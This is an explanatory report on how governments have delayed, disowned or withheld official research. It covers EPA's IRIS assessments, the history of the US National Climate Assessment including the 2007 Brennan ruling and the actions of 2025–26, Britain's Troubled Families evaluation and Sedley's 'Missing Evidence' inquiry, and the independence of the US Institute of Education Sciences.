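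Fotouhi also argues that IRIS staff combined too many cautious assumptions. His example is ethylene oxide, a gas that sterilises medical equipment. Critics say the IRIS value for it is at least 10,000 times lower than the level that occurs naturally in the body, but the two modelling choices whose effect he quantifies explain a factor of five at most. *A huge setback* (2026), an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica that Salon reprinted, reports that he had represented a company that uses the gas before he joined EPA. EPA replied that he had met all his ethics obligations and that any change to a standard or permit would still have to go through a public process.

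Fotouhi promised that every final IRIS assessment would stay public, along with information from unfinished ones. That promise had limited value for work EPA had never released. Salon reports that the administration has refused to publish an assessment of PFNA, one of the long-lasting "forever chemicals", which IRIS staff completed in April 2025. *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark* (Mulkey, August 2026) reported that the agency's cancer-risk estimates, which communities had used for decades to hold polluters accountable, were missing that year.

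Republicans in Congress introduced bills in 2025 to bar EPA from using IRIS assessments in rules and permits, but by May 2026 neither chamber had voted on them. The deputy administrator could end the IRIS programme with a six-page memo, without legislation, because no statute had created it.

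## The US National Climate Assessment, 2000 to 2026

Unlike IRIS, the National Climate Assessment is required by statute, the Global Change Research Act of 1990, so no president can lawfully cancel it. The assessments have continued, though usually late. But the act hasn't stopped officials from disclaiming an assessment, releasing one on a holiday weekend, dismissing the authors or taking the reports offline.

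Each assessment describes how the climate is changing in the United States and what that means for farms, coasts, water supplies and health. Federal agencies produce it with hundreds of outside scientists, most of them unpaid, and a small office called the US Global Change Research Program coordinates the work. Engineers and local officials use its projections to decide, for example, how large to make storm drains.

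### What Congress asked for

Section 106 of the act requires a White House council of science officials to prepare an assessment and submit it to the President and Congress "not less frequently than every 4 years", according to the text on GovInfo, the federal government's publishing site. In it, the council must interpret the programme's research and its uncertainties, analyse the effects of global change on areas from agriculture to biodiversity, and project major trends for the next 25 to 100 years.

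Congress did not specify who should write the assessment, how long it should be, whether the government must put it on a website or whether the president must endorse it. It named only the president and itself as recipients and gave the public no express right to read the document. It set no penalty for lateness, and administrations of both parties have been late.

| Assessment | Published | Interval |
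|---|---|---|
| First | October 2000 | 10 years after the act |
| Court-ordered | May 2008 | 7½ years after the first |
| Second | June 2009 | 1 year after the court-ordered one |
| Third | May 2014 | almost 5 years after the second |
| Fourth, volume 1 | November 2017 | 3½ years after the third |
| Fourth, volume 2 | November 2018 | 4½ years after the third |
| Fifth | November 2023 | 5 years after the fourth was complete |

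### A disclaimer for the first assessment

Mother Jones notes that the Clinton administration produced no comprehensive report until 2000. The administration published the first assessment a week before the election that brought George W. Bush to power. Opponents had already sued to stop it, including the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes climate regulation, and Senator James Inhofe, who later asked EPA to hold its formaldehyde assessment. The Bush administration settled the suit in September 2001, and the White House science office stated in a letter that the assessment was not a policy position or an official statement of the government.

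The institute sued again in August 2003, this time under the Information Quality Act, a 2000 law that requires agencies to check the quality of what they publish. The two sides settled that November, and the climate programme added a notice to its website that the assessment had not been subjected to the science office's guidelines under that law. This was true, but the office had adopted the guidelines in 2002, about two years after the assessment came out. The notice identified no mistake in the report, though a casual reader could easily have taken it for a warning about the science.

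Rick Piltz, who worked in the programme's office, resigned in 2005 and accused the White House of removing nearly all mention of the assessment from the programme's later plans and reports. He also gave the *New York Times* drafts of other climate reports. Philip Cooney, a member of the White House environmental staff and former oil-industry lobbyist, had edited them to emphasise uncertainty.

Disowning the assessment in these ways did not breach section 106. The Clinton administration had already delivered it to Congress, and the act did not require Bush's officials to cite or endorse it. They did have to send Congress a new assessment by November 2004.

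### The court order of 2007

The administration did not produce the new assessment. It also missed a July 2006 deadline to revise the national research plan, as the act requires every three years. The Center for Biological Diversity, Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth sued over both. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. Brennan* (2007), Judge Saundra Brown Armstrong of the federal district court for northern California ruled in their favour.

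The government did not dispute the dates. It argued that private groups had no right to sue, because Congress had not provided for citizen suits in the act and could judge for itself whether it had received what it asked for. It also claimed discretion over the timing, and said it was already preparing twenty-one reports that together would meet the requirement.

To sue in a US federal court, a plaintiff must have standing, which means a concrete injury that the court can remedy. The groups first argued that they had lost information. The judge accepted this for the research plan, because officials must publish a summary of it, but rejected it for the assessment, which officials must submit only to the president and Congress. The programme had promised in its guidelines to publish drafts of the assessment and invite comments. The judge found the promises clear but could not enforce them,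 because officials had never adopted the guidelines as binding rules.

The groups had more success with an argument about procedure. The act requires officials to take public comments on the research plan for at least sixty days. The plan guides the research that the assessment must interpret. The judge concluded that the public therefore has an indirect say in the assessment, and that officials had denied it that say by producing neither document. Some of the groups' members also had a personal stake, including a professor who studied coral reefs off Florida.

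After finding that the groups had standing, the judge held that Congress had given officials no choice about the deadlines. Earlier courts had refused to decide whether a report to Congress was good enough, reasoning that Congress could complain for itself. She distinguished those cases because here the officials had delivered nothing.

She ordered the administration to publish a summary of the research plan by 1 March 2008, to send the plan to Congress within ninety days after that, and to produce the assessment by 31 May 2008. She kept control of the case to make sure the administration complied. But she did not require the assessment to be a single volume, partly because the groups had not specifically asked for that and partly because Congress had not prescribed its form.

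Senator John Kerry and Representative Jay Inslee had tried to join the suit, arguing that Congress was entitled to the documents. The judge refused because only Congress as a whole was entitled to them. She suggested that they hold hearings, use subpoenas and budgets, or persuade their colleagues to amend the act to let citizens sue and give the public a right to the final assessment. Congress has not made either amendment.

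The Bush administration released an assessment on 29 May 2008, two days before the court's deadline and three and a half years after the statutory one. It drew mostly on existing studies and repeated the conclusion that humans had very likely caused most of the recent warming. The duty to report was enforceable, but it took a lawsuit, and the assessment came in the last year of Bush's presidency.

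### The day after Thanksgiving, 2018

The Trump administration published the fourth assessment in two volumes. The first, on the physical science, came out in November 2017 and attributed recent warming mainly to human activity, although the president had called climate change a hoax. The second covered the effects on the country and warned that if emissions kept growing at historic rates, yearly losses in some parts of the economy would reach hundreds of billions of dollars by the end of the century.

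Officials had planned to release the second volume in December 2018 but brought it forward to Friday 23 November, the day after Thanksgiving, when many Americans are travelling or shopping. Steven Milloy, who had served on Trump's EPA transition team, told the *New York Times* that releasing it then was better than trying to stop or alter it, because few people would be paying attention. If officials chose the date for that reason, the plan failed, because the report led many news bulletins that weekend.

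On the Monday, reporters asked Trump about the forecast of economic damage. He said he had read some of the report, then replied, "I don't believe it." He gave no reason, but his press office complained that the report relied largely on the most extreme scenario for future emissions. That objection was specific enough for other experts to check. The report also used lower scenarios, but many of its most striking figures came from the high one.

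The episode shows the duty to report at its most effective. An administration that disliked the findings published them in full, within a few weeks of the planned date, and President Trump could only say afterwards that he didn't believe them. In November 2020, after Trump had lost the election, his officials removed the director of the programme that would produce the next assessment and put David Legates, a prominent climate sceptic, in charge. Legates was gone by the time President Biden took office, too soon to shape the fifth assessment.

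### Dismissals and deletions in 2025

Trump acted earlier in his second term. In April 2025 the government cancelled the contract that supplied most of the programme's staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Global Change Research Program (USGCRP)*. On 28 April it emailed everyone working on the sixth assessment to say that they were "released from their roles" and that officials were reevaluating the report's "scope", as quoted in AFP's *US climate assessment thrown into doubt as Trump dismisses authors* (2025). The Los Angeles Times' *The Trump administration wants to revise the latest National Climate Assessment* (2026) puts the number dismissed at more than 400. The government gave no date for resuming the work.

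Jesse Keenan, a professor of sustainable real estate, called this "as close as it gets to a termination of the assessment", according to Eos' *U.S. National Climate Assessment Likely Dead After Contract Canceled* (2025). But the administration had not terminated anything in law. Congress never specified who should write the report, so the authors had no statutory right to their places, and the next deadline was more than two years away.

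At the end of June the programme's website, which had held all five published assessments, went offline. NASA at first said it would host the reports but decided two weeks later that it wouldn't. Its press secretary, Bethany Stevens, said that NASA had no legal duty to host them and that the programme had met its own duty by giving the reports to Congress. This matches Judge Armstrong's 2007 reading of the act. Because no statute required officials to keep the assessments online, they could remove them as easily as they could remove a web announcement about agreements to test AI models.

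Energy Secretary Chris Wright gave a different explanation when CNN asked him why the reports had disappeared: "Because we're reviewing them." He promised updated versions with comments, according to GPS Daily's *US to rewrite its past national climate reports*. But reviewing old reports doesn't require taking them down.

Anyone who knows what to look for can still read every assessment, so the deletion was less damaging than it sounds. E&E News' *It's the gold standard of US climate research* reports that the government deleted the interactive pages and "buried" the documents on other official sites. RealClimate, a blog run by climate scientists, links to copies in the library of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and keeps its own. But people who would have come across an assessment while planning a road or a reservoir are now less likely to find it, and they have lost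 the tools for looking up their own county.

### The Energy Department's replacement

Officials who shelve or disown an evaluation sometimes commission a replacement. In spring 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose five researchers who dispute much of mainstream climate science: John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. The Department of Energy called them the Climate Working Group and published their report on 29 July, the day EPA proposed to repeal its 2009 "endangerment finding", the determination that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. That finding had been the legal basis for federal limits on emissions from vehicles, power plants and factories.

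According to Eos' *The State of the Science 1 Year On*, the group concluded that warming from carbon dioxide "appears to be less damaging economically than commonly believed". It also found that US climate policies have "undetectably small direct impacts" on the global climate, and that historical data do not support claims that storms have become more frequent or intense.

Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp organised a joint response of over 400 pages from more than eighty-five scientists, who accused the group of citing studies selectively and misrepresenting them. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, for example, had tested decades of old climate models and found that most had predicted warming well. He complained that the group ignored that result and reproduced one chart from his paper's supplementary material to cast doubt on the models. The National Academies separately reviewed the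 evidence that September and concluded that EPA's 2009 endangerment finding had been accurate and that the evidence for it had since grown stronger.

Wright defended the report in its foreword, writing that he had picked the authors for their rigour and had exerted no control over their conclusions. The department also invited public comments and said that its own scientists had reviewed the text. Its claim to have welcomed debate has some force, because it published the report as a draft that critics could answer line by line. Its claim of internal review is much weaker. *DOE sees bigger role for climate contrarians, records show* (Waldman, 2026) quotes two of the reviewers, whose comments arrived eight and nine days before publication. One wrote that the topics "would take more time to properly review", and the other admitted lacking the technical depth of the department's laboratory scientists.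 The fifth assessment, by contrast, went through public comment and a review by the National Academies.

The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued over the working group in August 2025 under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which applies when the government asks a group of outsiders for collective advice. The act requires a balance of viewpoints and public meetings, as S&P Global's *Environmental groups challenge climate study used to justify endangerment finding repeal* (2025) explains. The group had five like-minded members and met in private. Wright told the court that he had disbanded it, but the case continued. The Justice Department eventually stopped contesting the violation, and the judge ordered the release of the group's records, according to E&E News' *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*.

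On 30 January 2026 Judge William Young ruled that the group "was a Federal Advisory Committee" and was not exempt from the act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares* (2026). According to the Climate Litigation Database, he also found that the government had repaired the injury by disclosing the records, and he dismissed EPA from the case because he saw no persuasive evidence that anyone outside the Energy Department had violated the act.

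The plaintiffs won a declaration and a large set of emails, but the judge did not order the department to withdraw the report. Two weeks later, EPA repealed the endangerment finding, relying mainly on a new reading of the Clean Air Act.

The emails revealed that the group had also been working against the National Climate Assessment. The Climate Working Group's undated draft *Summary of Errors in the Fifth National Climate Assessment* said that the assessment violated the Global Change Research Act and "must be replaced". A second draft, *NCA5 Critique Report* (2025), called the assessment biased towards excessive risk and faulted the National Academies for missing its flaws.

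### Amending the fifth assessment

On 25 August 2026 the climate programme proposed amending the fifth assessment, almost three years after its publication. The proposal concerns RCP8.5, a scenario in which the world burns ever more coal, oil and gas and warms by at least 4°C above pre-industrial levels. Officials wrote that this scenario and its equivalents "are not policy relevant, and should not be used in authoritative federal work products", according to the Los Angeles Times.

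Some of the science supports them. Hausfather and a colleague argued in 2020 that researchers should stop presenting RCP8.5 as "business as usual", and UN scientists judged the worst case implausible earlier in 2026, according to Frazin's *Trump Administration Proposes Changes To Biden-Era Climate Report* (2026). In The Daily Wire's *White House Ditches Outdated Climate Nightmares for Real World Policy*, a supporter of the amendment complains that a scenario for stress-testing models gradually came to be treated as the expected future, and that many chapters of the assessment depend on it. If so, a clear warning would help readers of those chapters.

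But the proposal goes further than a warning. A scientist can say that RCP8.5 is a poor central forecast without wanting federal agencies to stop using it altogether, because even implausible cases help the designer of a dam or a nuclear plant see what happens if things go much worse than expected. Scientists usually replace outdated scenarios with better ones in the next assessment, as they already plan to do in the next international report.

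Critics also object to the procedure. Carlos Martinez of the Union of Concerned Scientists told the Los Angeles Times that revising a finished assessment was unprecedented and that officials had not consulted its authors. California's attorney general, who opposed the plan with other states, objects that the programme doesn't identify who prepared or reviewed the amendment (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration Interference on Climate Assessment, Supports Scientists*). He argues that this breaches federal information-quality rules. The Competitive Enterprise Institute used the same body of law to get its disclaimer in 2003.

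The officials base the amendment on an executive order of May 2025 that tells agencies to avoid "highly unlikely or overly precautionary assumptions". As in 2003, officials are judging an assessment by a standard introduced after it was written. By the 9 September deadline, the programme had received about 100 comments and had not said when it would decide.

### Who is writing the sixth assessment

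Matthew Wielicki, a former University of Alabama geochemist who has called climate change an "imaginary problem", now runs the programme and is responsible for the sixth assessment. Eos' *A Climate Skeptic Will Oversee the National Climate Assessment* reports that in December 2025 the administration invited the group of climate sceptics who wrote the Energy Department's report to replace the dismissed authors. A White House spokesperson said the programme had long served "political agendas instead of sound science" and would now fulfil its legal mandate.

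The idea was at least seven months old by then. In May 2025 Travis Fisher, who organised the Energy Department's report, wrote to its authors that he expected the government to ask each of them to help with the next assessment. Spencer replied, "I thought that's what we have been working on." Fisher later denied to Waldman that the group had been preparing the assessment itself, and said he had hoped to produce something useful to whoever ran it. It is unclear how far the new authors have got. On 29 June 2026, Wielicki was still asking readers on social media what they would like the assessment to include.

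The dismissed authors had planned to publish in 2028, but the statutory deadline falls in 2027, four years after the fifth assessment (Howard and Arnell, 2025, *Suppressing the National Climate Assessment Is Illegal and Economically Unwise*). Anyone who wants to repeat the *Brennan* suit will probably have to wait until November 2027, because officials will not have missed a deadline before then. Other courts are also free to reject Judge Armstrong's reasoning on standing.

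The suit would be even harder to win if the administration delivered a short, one-sided assessment on time. Judges have generally left it to Congress to decide whether a report it ordered is adequate, and section 106 does not require a large or balanced group of authors. Opponents could instead sue under the advisory-committee law, citing the January 2026 ruling as precedent. But that law does not cover groups made up entirely of federal employees, so the administration could avoid it by hiring the authors.

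Outside the government, the American Geophysical Union and the American Meteorological Society are publishing a series of papers called the US Climate Collection. The first, *Research Priorities for Robust Climate Assessments in the United States* (2026), came out in September, and many of its authors had been working on the sixth assessment. It reviews what scientists have learned since 2023 and identifies topics ready for a new synthesis and gaps that need more research. According to UA.News' *Dismissed US scientists publish climate report*, these topics include heat combined with wildfire smoke, risks to farming and the indirect economic costs of climate change.

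The scientists do not present the collection as a replacement for the federal assessment. A city engineer can use its findings as readily as a government report's, but section 106 requires the executive branch to submit the assessment, so nothing the scientists publish will count towards the 2027 deadline.

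## Britain's Troubled Families evaluation and the rules on publishing research

No British statute required anyone to publish the evaluation of the Troubled Families programme, whereas American law requires officials to deliver a National Climate Assessment. Under a civil-service protocol, departments were supposed to publish their social research promptly, but the evaluation came out about a year late, two months after someone leaked its main finding to the BBC.

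After the riots of August 2011, the prime minister, David Cameron, promised to "turn around" England's 120,000 most troubled families by 2015. The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending auditor, describes the resulting programme in its briefing *The Troubled Families programme* (2016). The Department for Communities and Local Government ran it from April 2012 with £448 million from six departments. Families qualified if they had a record of crime or antisocial behaviour, a child missing school and an adult on out-of-work benefits. Families who met only two of these criteria qualified if they also cost public services a lot or had serious health problems.

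### How councils turned around 98.9 per cent

Councils could claim up to £4,000 for each family, partly for taking it on and partly for results. In the first year they got £3,200 at the start and up to £800 for results, and by the third year the split was £1,600 and £2,400. A family counted as turned around if its children were attending school and its offending and antisocial behaviour had fallen enough over six months. It also counted if an adult had left benefits and stayed in work for three or six months, depending on the benefit. Councils certified their own results and did not have to show that an improvement lasted.

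In June 2015 the department announced that councils had turned around 116,654 of 117,910 families, or 98.9 per cent. This percentage measured progress towards a target, not a success rate, because 117,910 was the number of families the department had asked councils to help. Councils could work with more, and the department did not record how many extra families they took on or how many they failed to turn around. A council with a target of 100 could have worked with 200 families, succeeded with half of them and scored 100 per cent.

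Ministers also claimed that the programme had saved taxpayers £1.2 billion by March 2015. Officials had taken the average saving per family in seven "exemplar" councils, £11,200, and multiplied it by the 105,671 families helped by then. The saving per family ranged from £4,740 in Derbyshire to £48,724 in Staffordshire. The National Audit Office pointed out that the £1.2 billion did not account for the programme's cost or for savings that would have happened without it. People tend to enter such schemes when their problems are at their worst, so some would have improved anyway.

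### What the evaluators found

To find out how many, the department hired a consortium led by the research firm Ecorys in early 2013. The evaluation had six strands, including interviews with families and case studies of councils. Two strands measured impact against a comparison group. The independent National Institute of Economic and Social Research (NIESR) used national records, such as the police and school databases, to compare participants with similar families outside the programme. Two survey firms compared families a year into the programme with families just starting it.

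NIESR found no consistent sign that the programme had made a real difference to outcomes including employment, benefits, school attendance and child welfare, according to Puffett (2016), in *Troubled Families programme 'has little impact'*. Day, Bryson and colleagues (2016) reached the same conclusion in the consortium's summary, *National Evaluation of the Troubled Families Programme*. Participants' lives had changed, but so had those of comparable families who got no help from the programme, according to Community Care's *Troubled Families scheme ‘had no significant impact’* (2016). The survey results were slightly more positive, because families a year into the programme felt more confident that their worst problems were behind them.

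The department blamed the late publication on the evaluation's complexity and on problems with its method and data. The data did have weaknesses. In the first round of one strand describing the families and their problems, only 133 of 150 areas sent usable returns, and some may have picked families they already knew a lot about. Poor data can also hide a real effect, so the evaluators' result doesn't prove that the programme did nothing. If a council's list of participants is wrong, for example, some families in the comparison group will have had the same help, and the two groups will look more alike than they should.

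But the department was less careful with its own claims. It published the £1.2 billion figure even though five of the seven councils had supplied data for only a sample of their families and the calculation had no comparison group. If its officials thought the NIESR study was too weak to release, they should have thought the savings estimate was even weaker.

### Thirteen months

The evaluators produced their final reports in September 2015, according to NIESR's *National Evaluation of the Troubled Families Programme*. The department had told auditors in June that it would publish late that year, but it did not. In August 2016 the BBC's *Newsnight* reported leaked findings that the programme had no discernible effect on crime, truancy or unemployment. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, announced an inquiry the next month, and the department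 said it aimed to publish before the hearing.

The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, told the Commons that she had been asking for the six reports since 5 October. They appeared at six in the evening on 17 October, less than two days before the hearing on the 19th, and ran to 800 pages, according to *Tuesday 18th October 2016* in Hansard, the official record of debates.

Louise Casey, the official who led the programme until 2015, denied asking anyone to sit on the report and said there was "no way on god's earth" that suppressing it would have helped the department. Civil Service World's *I did not ask DCLG to sit on critical Troubled Families report* adds that she criticised NIESR for publishing its analysis separately, because the press then ignored the rest of the evaluation. She had a point about the coverage, but reporters were right to lead with NIESR's strand because it was one of only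 two that tested whether the programme worked.

No public document shows a minister ordering the delay, and checking difficult data may explain some of it. It is harder to believe that the checks ended two days before a parliamentary hearing by coincidence. In December 2016 the committee called the department "evasive" about its reasons for the delay, according to The MJ's *PAC*, and said the £1.2 billion claim was an overstatement. It also found that payment by results had led some councils to hurry families through the programme.

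By then a larger second phase, for up to 400,000 more families, had been running for over a year. The Treasury had announced it in June 2013, a few months after hiring the evaluators, so the decision to expand never depended on their findings. Ministers were entitled to stand by the programme after the evaluation came out, and they did. The second phase got a better evaluation, which followed families for longer, and Parliament passed a law in 2016 requiring the minister to publish a progress report every year. The fourth evaluation update, *National evaluation of the Troubled Families Programme 2015 to 2020*, found positive effects on several outcomes against a matched comparison group. That is decent evidence for the later programme, but it doesn't support the claims made for the first one, which had different rules for eligibility and payment.

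### Sedley's inquiry

Two months before the leak, Sir Stephen Sedley, a retired appeal judge, had reported on delays in publishing research that government commissions from outsiders. Sense about Science, a charity that campaigns for the open use of evidence, had asked him to investigate. In *Missing Evidence* (Sedley, 2016), he put government spending on policy research at about £2.5 billion a year, but nobody could tell him how many studies that money paid for.

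Sedley sent freedom-of-information requests to 24 departments and two agencies, asking what research they had commissioned. Both agencies sent full lists, but only four departments did. Four other departments kept public databases. By his count, ten departments replied that finding out would cost too much. The defence ministry's research laboratory said it might need 160 working days. Sedley used the term "ghost research" for work that officials can no longer trace, often because the one civil servant who knew about it has changed jobs.

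Sedley found three main causes of delay. Officials held findings back to fit the timing of policy announcements, they were unsure how to handle peer review, and they disagreed about what counted as research. He thought the first was the hardest to fix. Downing Street schedules announcements on a calendar called the Grid, and one witness said no report could come out without a slot on it. She said advisers had delayed a 200-page report on mental health because two of its pages, on recession and depression, clashed with a speech about the economy.

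A steering committee from three departments approved a study of food banks in June 2013, but it did not come out until February 2014. The study cited benefit changes as an important reason for the sudden money problems that drive people to food banks. In July 2013, while it was still unpublished, a welfare minister, Lord Freud, rejected any link between benefit changes and the growing use of food banks. The environment department said it had been waiting for peer review, but the researchers said that the first reviews were positive and that officials raised concerns about policy afterwards.

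Sedley found no recent evidence that departments had suppressed research indefinitely. In *Cock-up, not conspiracy, conceals evidence for policy*, Jill Rutter of the Institute for Government, a think tank, read his report as showing that disorganisation was the main cause. Disorganisation explains the missing lists better than it explains the worst delays. Sedley thought politics had played some part in holding back the studies of food banks, immigration and foreign drug laws. The communities department was one of the four that gave him a full list, so bad record-keeping doesn't explain what happened to the Troubled Families evaluation.

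Lord Young, a minister, drew on the report in the government's defence. He told the House of Lords in June 2017 that the problem Sedley had identified was "not suppression but delay", according to Hansard's *Government-commissioned Research Debate* (2017). But Sedley had also said that delay can do as much damage as suppression, because Parliament and the press need the evidence while a policy is still being debated.

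### Leaks and slower routes

Leaks soon led to publication in several of these cases. In March 2014 *Newsnight* reported that Downing Street was withholding a civil-service analysis of immigration and unemployment. Downing Street sources said it wasn't finished, but the Home Office published it two days later. The Troubled Families reports were published ten weeks after the leak, and that also took pressure from a parliamentary committee. By contrast, someone who asked the environment department in December 2013 for its study of fracking's effects on the rural economy first got a heavily redacted version. The department released the full text in July 2015, after the Information Commissioner ordered it to.

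But a leak requires somebody willing to risk their job. British civil servants must keep official information confidential, and the whistleblowing law protects disclosures about matters such as crimes, dangers to health and breaches of legal duty. Disclosing that an evaluation is late will seldom qualify for that protection. A leak also gives readers a journalist's account of the findings without the methods they would need to judge them.

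Researchers can sometimes publish a study themselves. In 2007 a team at the University of Bristol published its study of marriage visas after the Home Office declined to release it. The team argued against raising the minimum age from 18 to 21. The government raised it anyway, and in 2011 the Supreme Court ruled against the change because there was no robust evidence that it would deter forced marriages. Researchers' freedom to publish depends on their contract. Witnesses told Sedley that most contracts bar the department from "unreasonably" withholding permission to publish, but the food-bank contract seems to have let the department refuse without giving a reason.

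### The twelve-week rule

Government Social Research, the professional body for social researchers in the civil service, has a publication protocol that should have prevented these delays. It was only guidance until 2015, when the profession made it a formal protocol, reportedly because some departments had stopped publishing openly. Its five principles, listed on the Government Social Research page, require departments to make their research public, release it promptly, release it in a way that promotes trust, plan how to communicate it and make clear who is responsible for the release. The protocol binds departments but not agencies or other public bodies. It covers only social research, so it doesn't apply to, for example, the technical tests that Britain's AI Security Institute runs on AI models.

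"Promptly" means within twelve weeks of the department agreeing the final version. Officials can keep the twelve weeks from starting by continuing to ask for changes, which is the same gap that American law on drafts leaves. The communities department could argue that it had no agreed version until it had settled its worries about the data.

The civil service enforces the protocol itself. In 2022 the Treasury minister John Glen was asked what happened to departments that broke it, and his answer is reproduced as Parallel Parliament's *Government* (2022). He said a department that misses the time limit for publishing must tell its head of social research and record why, and that an election is one acceptable reason. The heads of profession monitor how often departments publish on time and report to the profession's board, and persistent problems go to more senior analysts. Glen mentioned no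 penalty, and nobody in the chain can publish a study over a minister's objection.

The monitoring should produce a compliance rate, but the government does not appear to publish one, and the information that is public is patchy. The Welsh Government assessed itself and reported no breaches up to 2018, according to the Open Government Partnership's *Government Social Research Publication Protocol*. The partnership's reviewer saw no sign that the protocol had made research easier to get. The Scottish Government, which has its own compatible procedures, has released a list of late reports. One, on the effects of past policies on Gypsy and Traveller communities, was due in March 2024 and appeared in June 2025.

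### A register of evaluations

Sedley's main recommendation was a single public register of commissioned research. Britain now has one for evaluations. The Evaluation Task Force, a joint unit of the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, has required departments to register their evaluations since April 2024 and opened the register to the public on 31 March 2025, according to the Civil Service blog's *Public Launch of the Evaluation Registry* (2025). By May 2026 the register held more than 1,400 completed evaluations and 400 planned or under way.

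The planned evaluations matter most. Blumenau, Nila and Rigterink explain in *Transparency in Government Evaluation Research (T I G E R)*, their guidance for the task force, that departments must register an evaluation within twelve weeks of approving it and before they collect any data. Departments therefore commit themselves, with an expected publication date, before anyone knows whether the results will be embarrassing. They may leave out work exempt under the Freedom of Information Act, but in the register's early months the task force knew of only one such case, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments*.

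This should greatly reduce the amount of ghost research. It would have helped less with the Troubled Families evaluation, which was never secret. Auditors had published the expected dates twice, and the department missed both. Someone still has to notice when a date passes and be able to act, and the task force itself reports to ministers.

Jonathan Portes, a co-author of the NIESR study, warned Sedley that strict rules could backfire, because ministers who know that research will come out on a fixed timetable will commission less of it. He wanted the main departments to have independent evaluation offices, with budgets protected for several years and the right to choose what to study and publish the results. Sedley thought such an overhaul unlikely and replied that departments with registers were among the most active in research. This is only modest reassurance, because the environment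 department, which has a register and does a lot of research, needs science for much of its work, and a register leaves ministers in control of timing. Portes's worry applies to politically awkward studies, which a minister could decide not to order.

### After an election

By convention, British ministers cannot see the papers of a previous government of a different party, whereas an incoming American administration can read the agency files its predecessor left. Margaret Thatcher set out the rule for Parliament in 1980, and it has no basis in statute. It covers ministers' private deliberations and the advice officials gave them, with exceptions such as the written opinions of the government's senior lawyers and anything already public. The civil service keeps the papers and continues to use them. The convention is meant to let ministers and officials speak frankly without fear that their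 opponents will soon read the papers.

The convention did not contribute to the Troubled Families delay, because Theresa May's government, which took over in July 2016, was Conservative like Cameron's. It would matter for a study still unpublished when Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024. Officials can give the new minister the report itself, because a contractor's findings are not advice to ministers, and they can write a fresh note about it. They should not hand over the old file of advice and comments, so the new minister may never learn that a predecessor asked for a conclusion to be softened, or why the study was late.

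This removes a check that might otherwise work well, since a new government has good reason to expose findings its opponents buried. Officials may also see little point in publishing a study of a policy that the new ministers are about to abandon. Sedley heard a suggestion that incoming governments sometimes send their predecessors' research straight to the National Archives, though he gave no example. None of the protocol's five principles exempts research ordered by a previous government, so the twelve-week limit should still apply. The register also lets new ministers and the public find a study's title and expected date without opening the old government's files.

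## The US Institute of Education Sciences

Jonathan Portes wanted British departments to have independent evaluation offices with the right to publish their results. The US Department of Education has had something close to that since 2002. By law, the director of its Institute of Education Sciences (IES) can publish evaluations without the education secretary's approval. In 2025 the Trump administration halted much of the institute's work without challenging that right. It cancelled the contracts of the outside researchers who did most of the studies and dismissed most of the staff, so many evaluations ended before they produced a report.

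### A director who needs no permission

The U.S. Congress created the institute in *Public Law 107-279* (2002), the Education Sciences Reform Act. The institute collects statistics, pays for research and evaluates federal education programmes. The act requires it to keep this work free of partisan influence. The president appoints the director for a six-year term, with the Senate's consent, so a director can remain in office after the president who appointed them has left.

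The president also appoints, with the Senate's consent, a board of fifteen voting members, at least eight of whom must be researchers. The board approves the institute's priorities and peer-review procedures. It must meet in public and report to Congress every July on, among other things, whether the institute's evaluations are unbiased.

Section 186 lets the director publish research, statistics and evaluations "without the approval of the Secretary or any other office of the Department". The director must first have each report peer reviewed and send the secretary an advance copy, but the secretary cannot block publication.

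This right has limits. The act says the director "may" publish, so a director who wants to avoid a quarrel can delay a report. The act requires the institute to disseminate its findings widely, but it sets no general deadline for evaluations. The right doesn't cover material exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act, such as internal advice. The president can also remove the director or any board member before their term ends.

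The secretary also keeps some control over resources. The act requires the secretary to delegate the institute's work to the director, except for "administrative and support functions". That phrase could cover a good deal of hiring and procurement, although other sections let the director sign contracts for evaluations. The institute also depends on Congress for money each year, because the act's authorisation of funding lapsed after fiscal 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Education Sciences Reform Act (ESRA)*.

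Of the four protections, the institute has a basis in statute and a right to publish. It also has a few duties to report, such as sending the president and Congress an annual volume of statistics, the *Condition of Education*, by 1 June each year. Its director has almost no protection from dismissal.

President George W. Bush tried to narrow the right to publish on the day he signed the act. He asserted in a written statement that the director should publish reports under the secretary's supervision, which seemed to contradict the act (Education Week, 2002). A former head of the department's statistics centre called the statement "really quite unusual".

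### An unwelcome result, published

Six years later the institute published an evaluation with disappointing results for one of Bush's programmes. Reading First, part of his No Child Left Behind Act, gave states about $1 billion a year to improve reading instruction in the early grades, mainly in poor areas. Congress had ordered the evaluation, and the institute released the final report, the *Reading First Impact Study*, in November 2008, while Bush was still president. Bush had also appointed the institute's director, Grover Whitehurst.

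Districts had chosen their neediest schools for the money, so the researchers couldn't simply compare schools that got it with schools that didn't. But many districts had ranked their schools, by poverty or past reading scores for example, and funded those on one side of a cutoff. Schools just above and just below a cutoff tend to be very similar apart from the funding, so researchers can estimate the money's effect by comparing schools around the cutoff and adjusting for their rank. The study used this method, called regression discontinuity, for nearly all of its 248 schools, in thirteen states.

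Teachers in the funded schools spent more time on the recommended methods, such as phonics and vocabulary work, in the first two grades. But the study found no statistically significant improvement in reading comprehension in any of the three grades it tested. The programme's defenders objected that many comparison schools had adopted similar methods without the grant. If so, the study measured the effect of the extra money better than the effect of the methods. That would limit what the study proved, but it would not justify withholding it.

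It is hard to know how much the right to publish mattered here. Congress had asked for the study and was expecting it, so withholding the report would have caused a row. It would also have saved very little, because Congress had already cut the programme's budget by more than half after the department's inspector general found conflicts of interest in how officials ran the programme.

### Stopping the work

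On 10 February 2025 dozens of researchers and contractors received notices to stop work at once on studies for the institute, according to Education Week (2025). That night the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting initiative led by Elon Musk, announced that it had ended 89 Education Department contracts totalling $881 million. Chalkbeat's *Crucial research halted as DOGE abruptly terminates Education Department contracts* (2025) reports that many of these contracts were for research and programme evaluation. ProPublica put the total above $900 million. Three days later the department cancelled its contracts with ten regional education laboratories, which the 2002 act requires the institute to fund, and said it would replace them.

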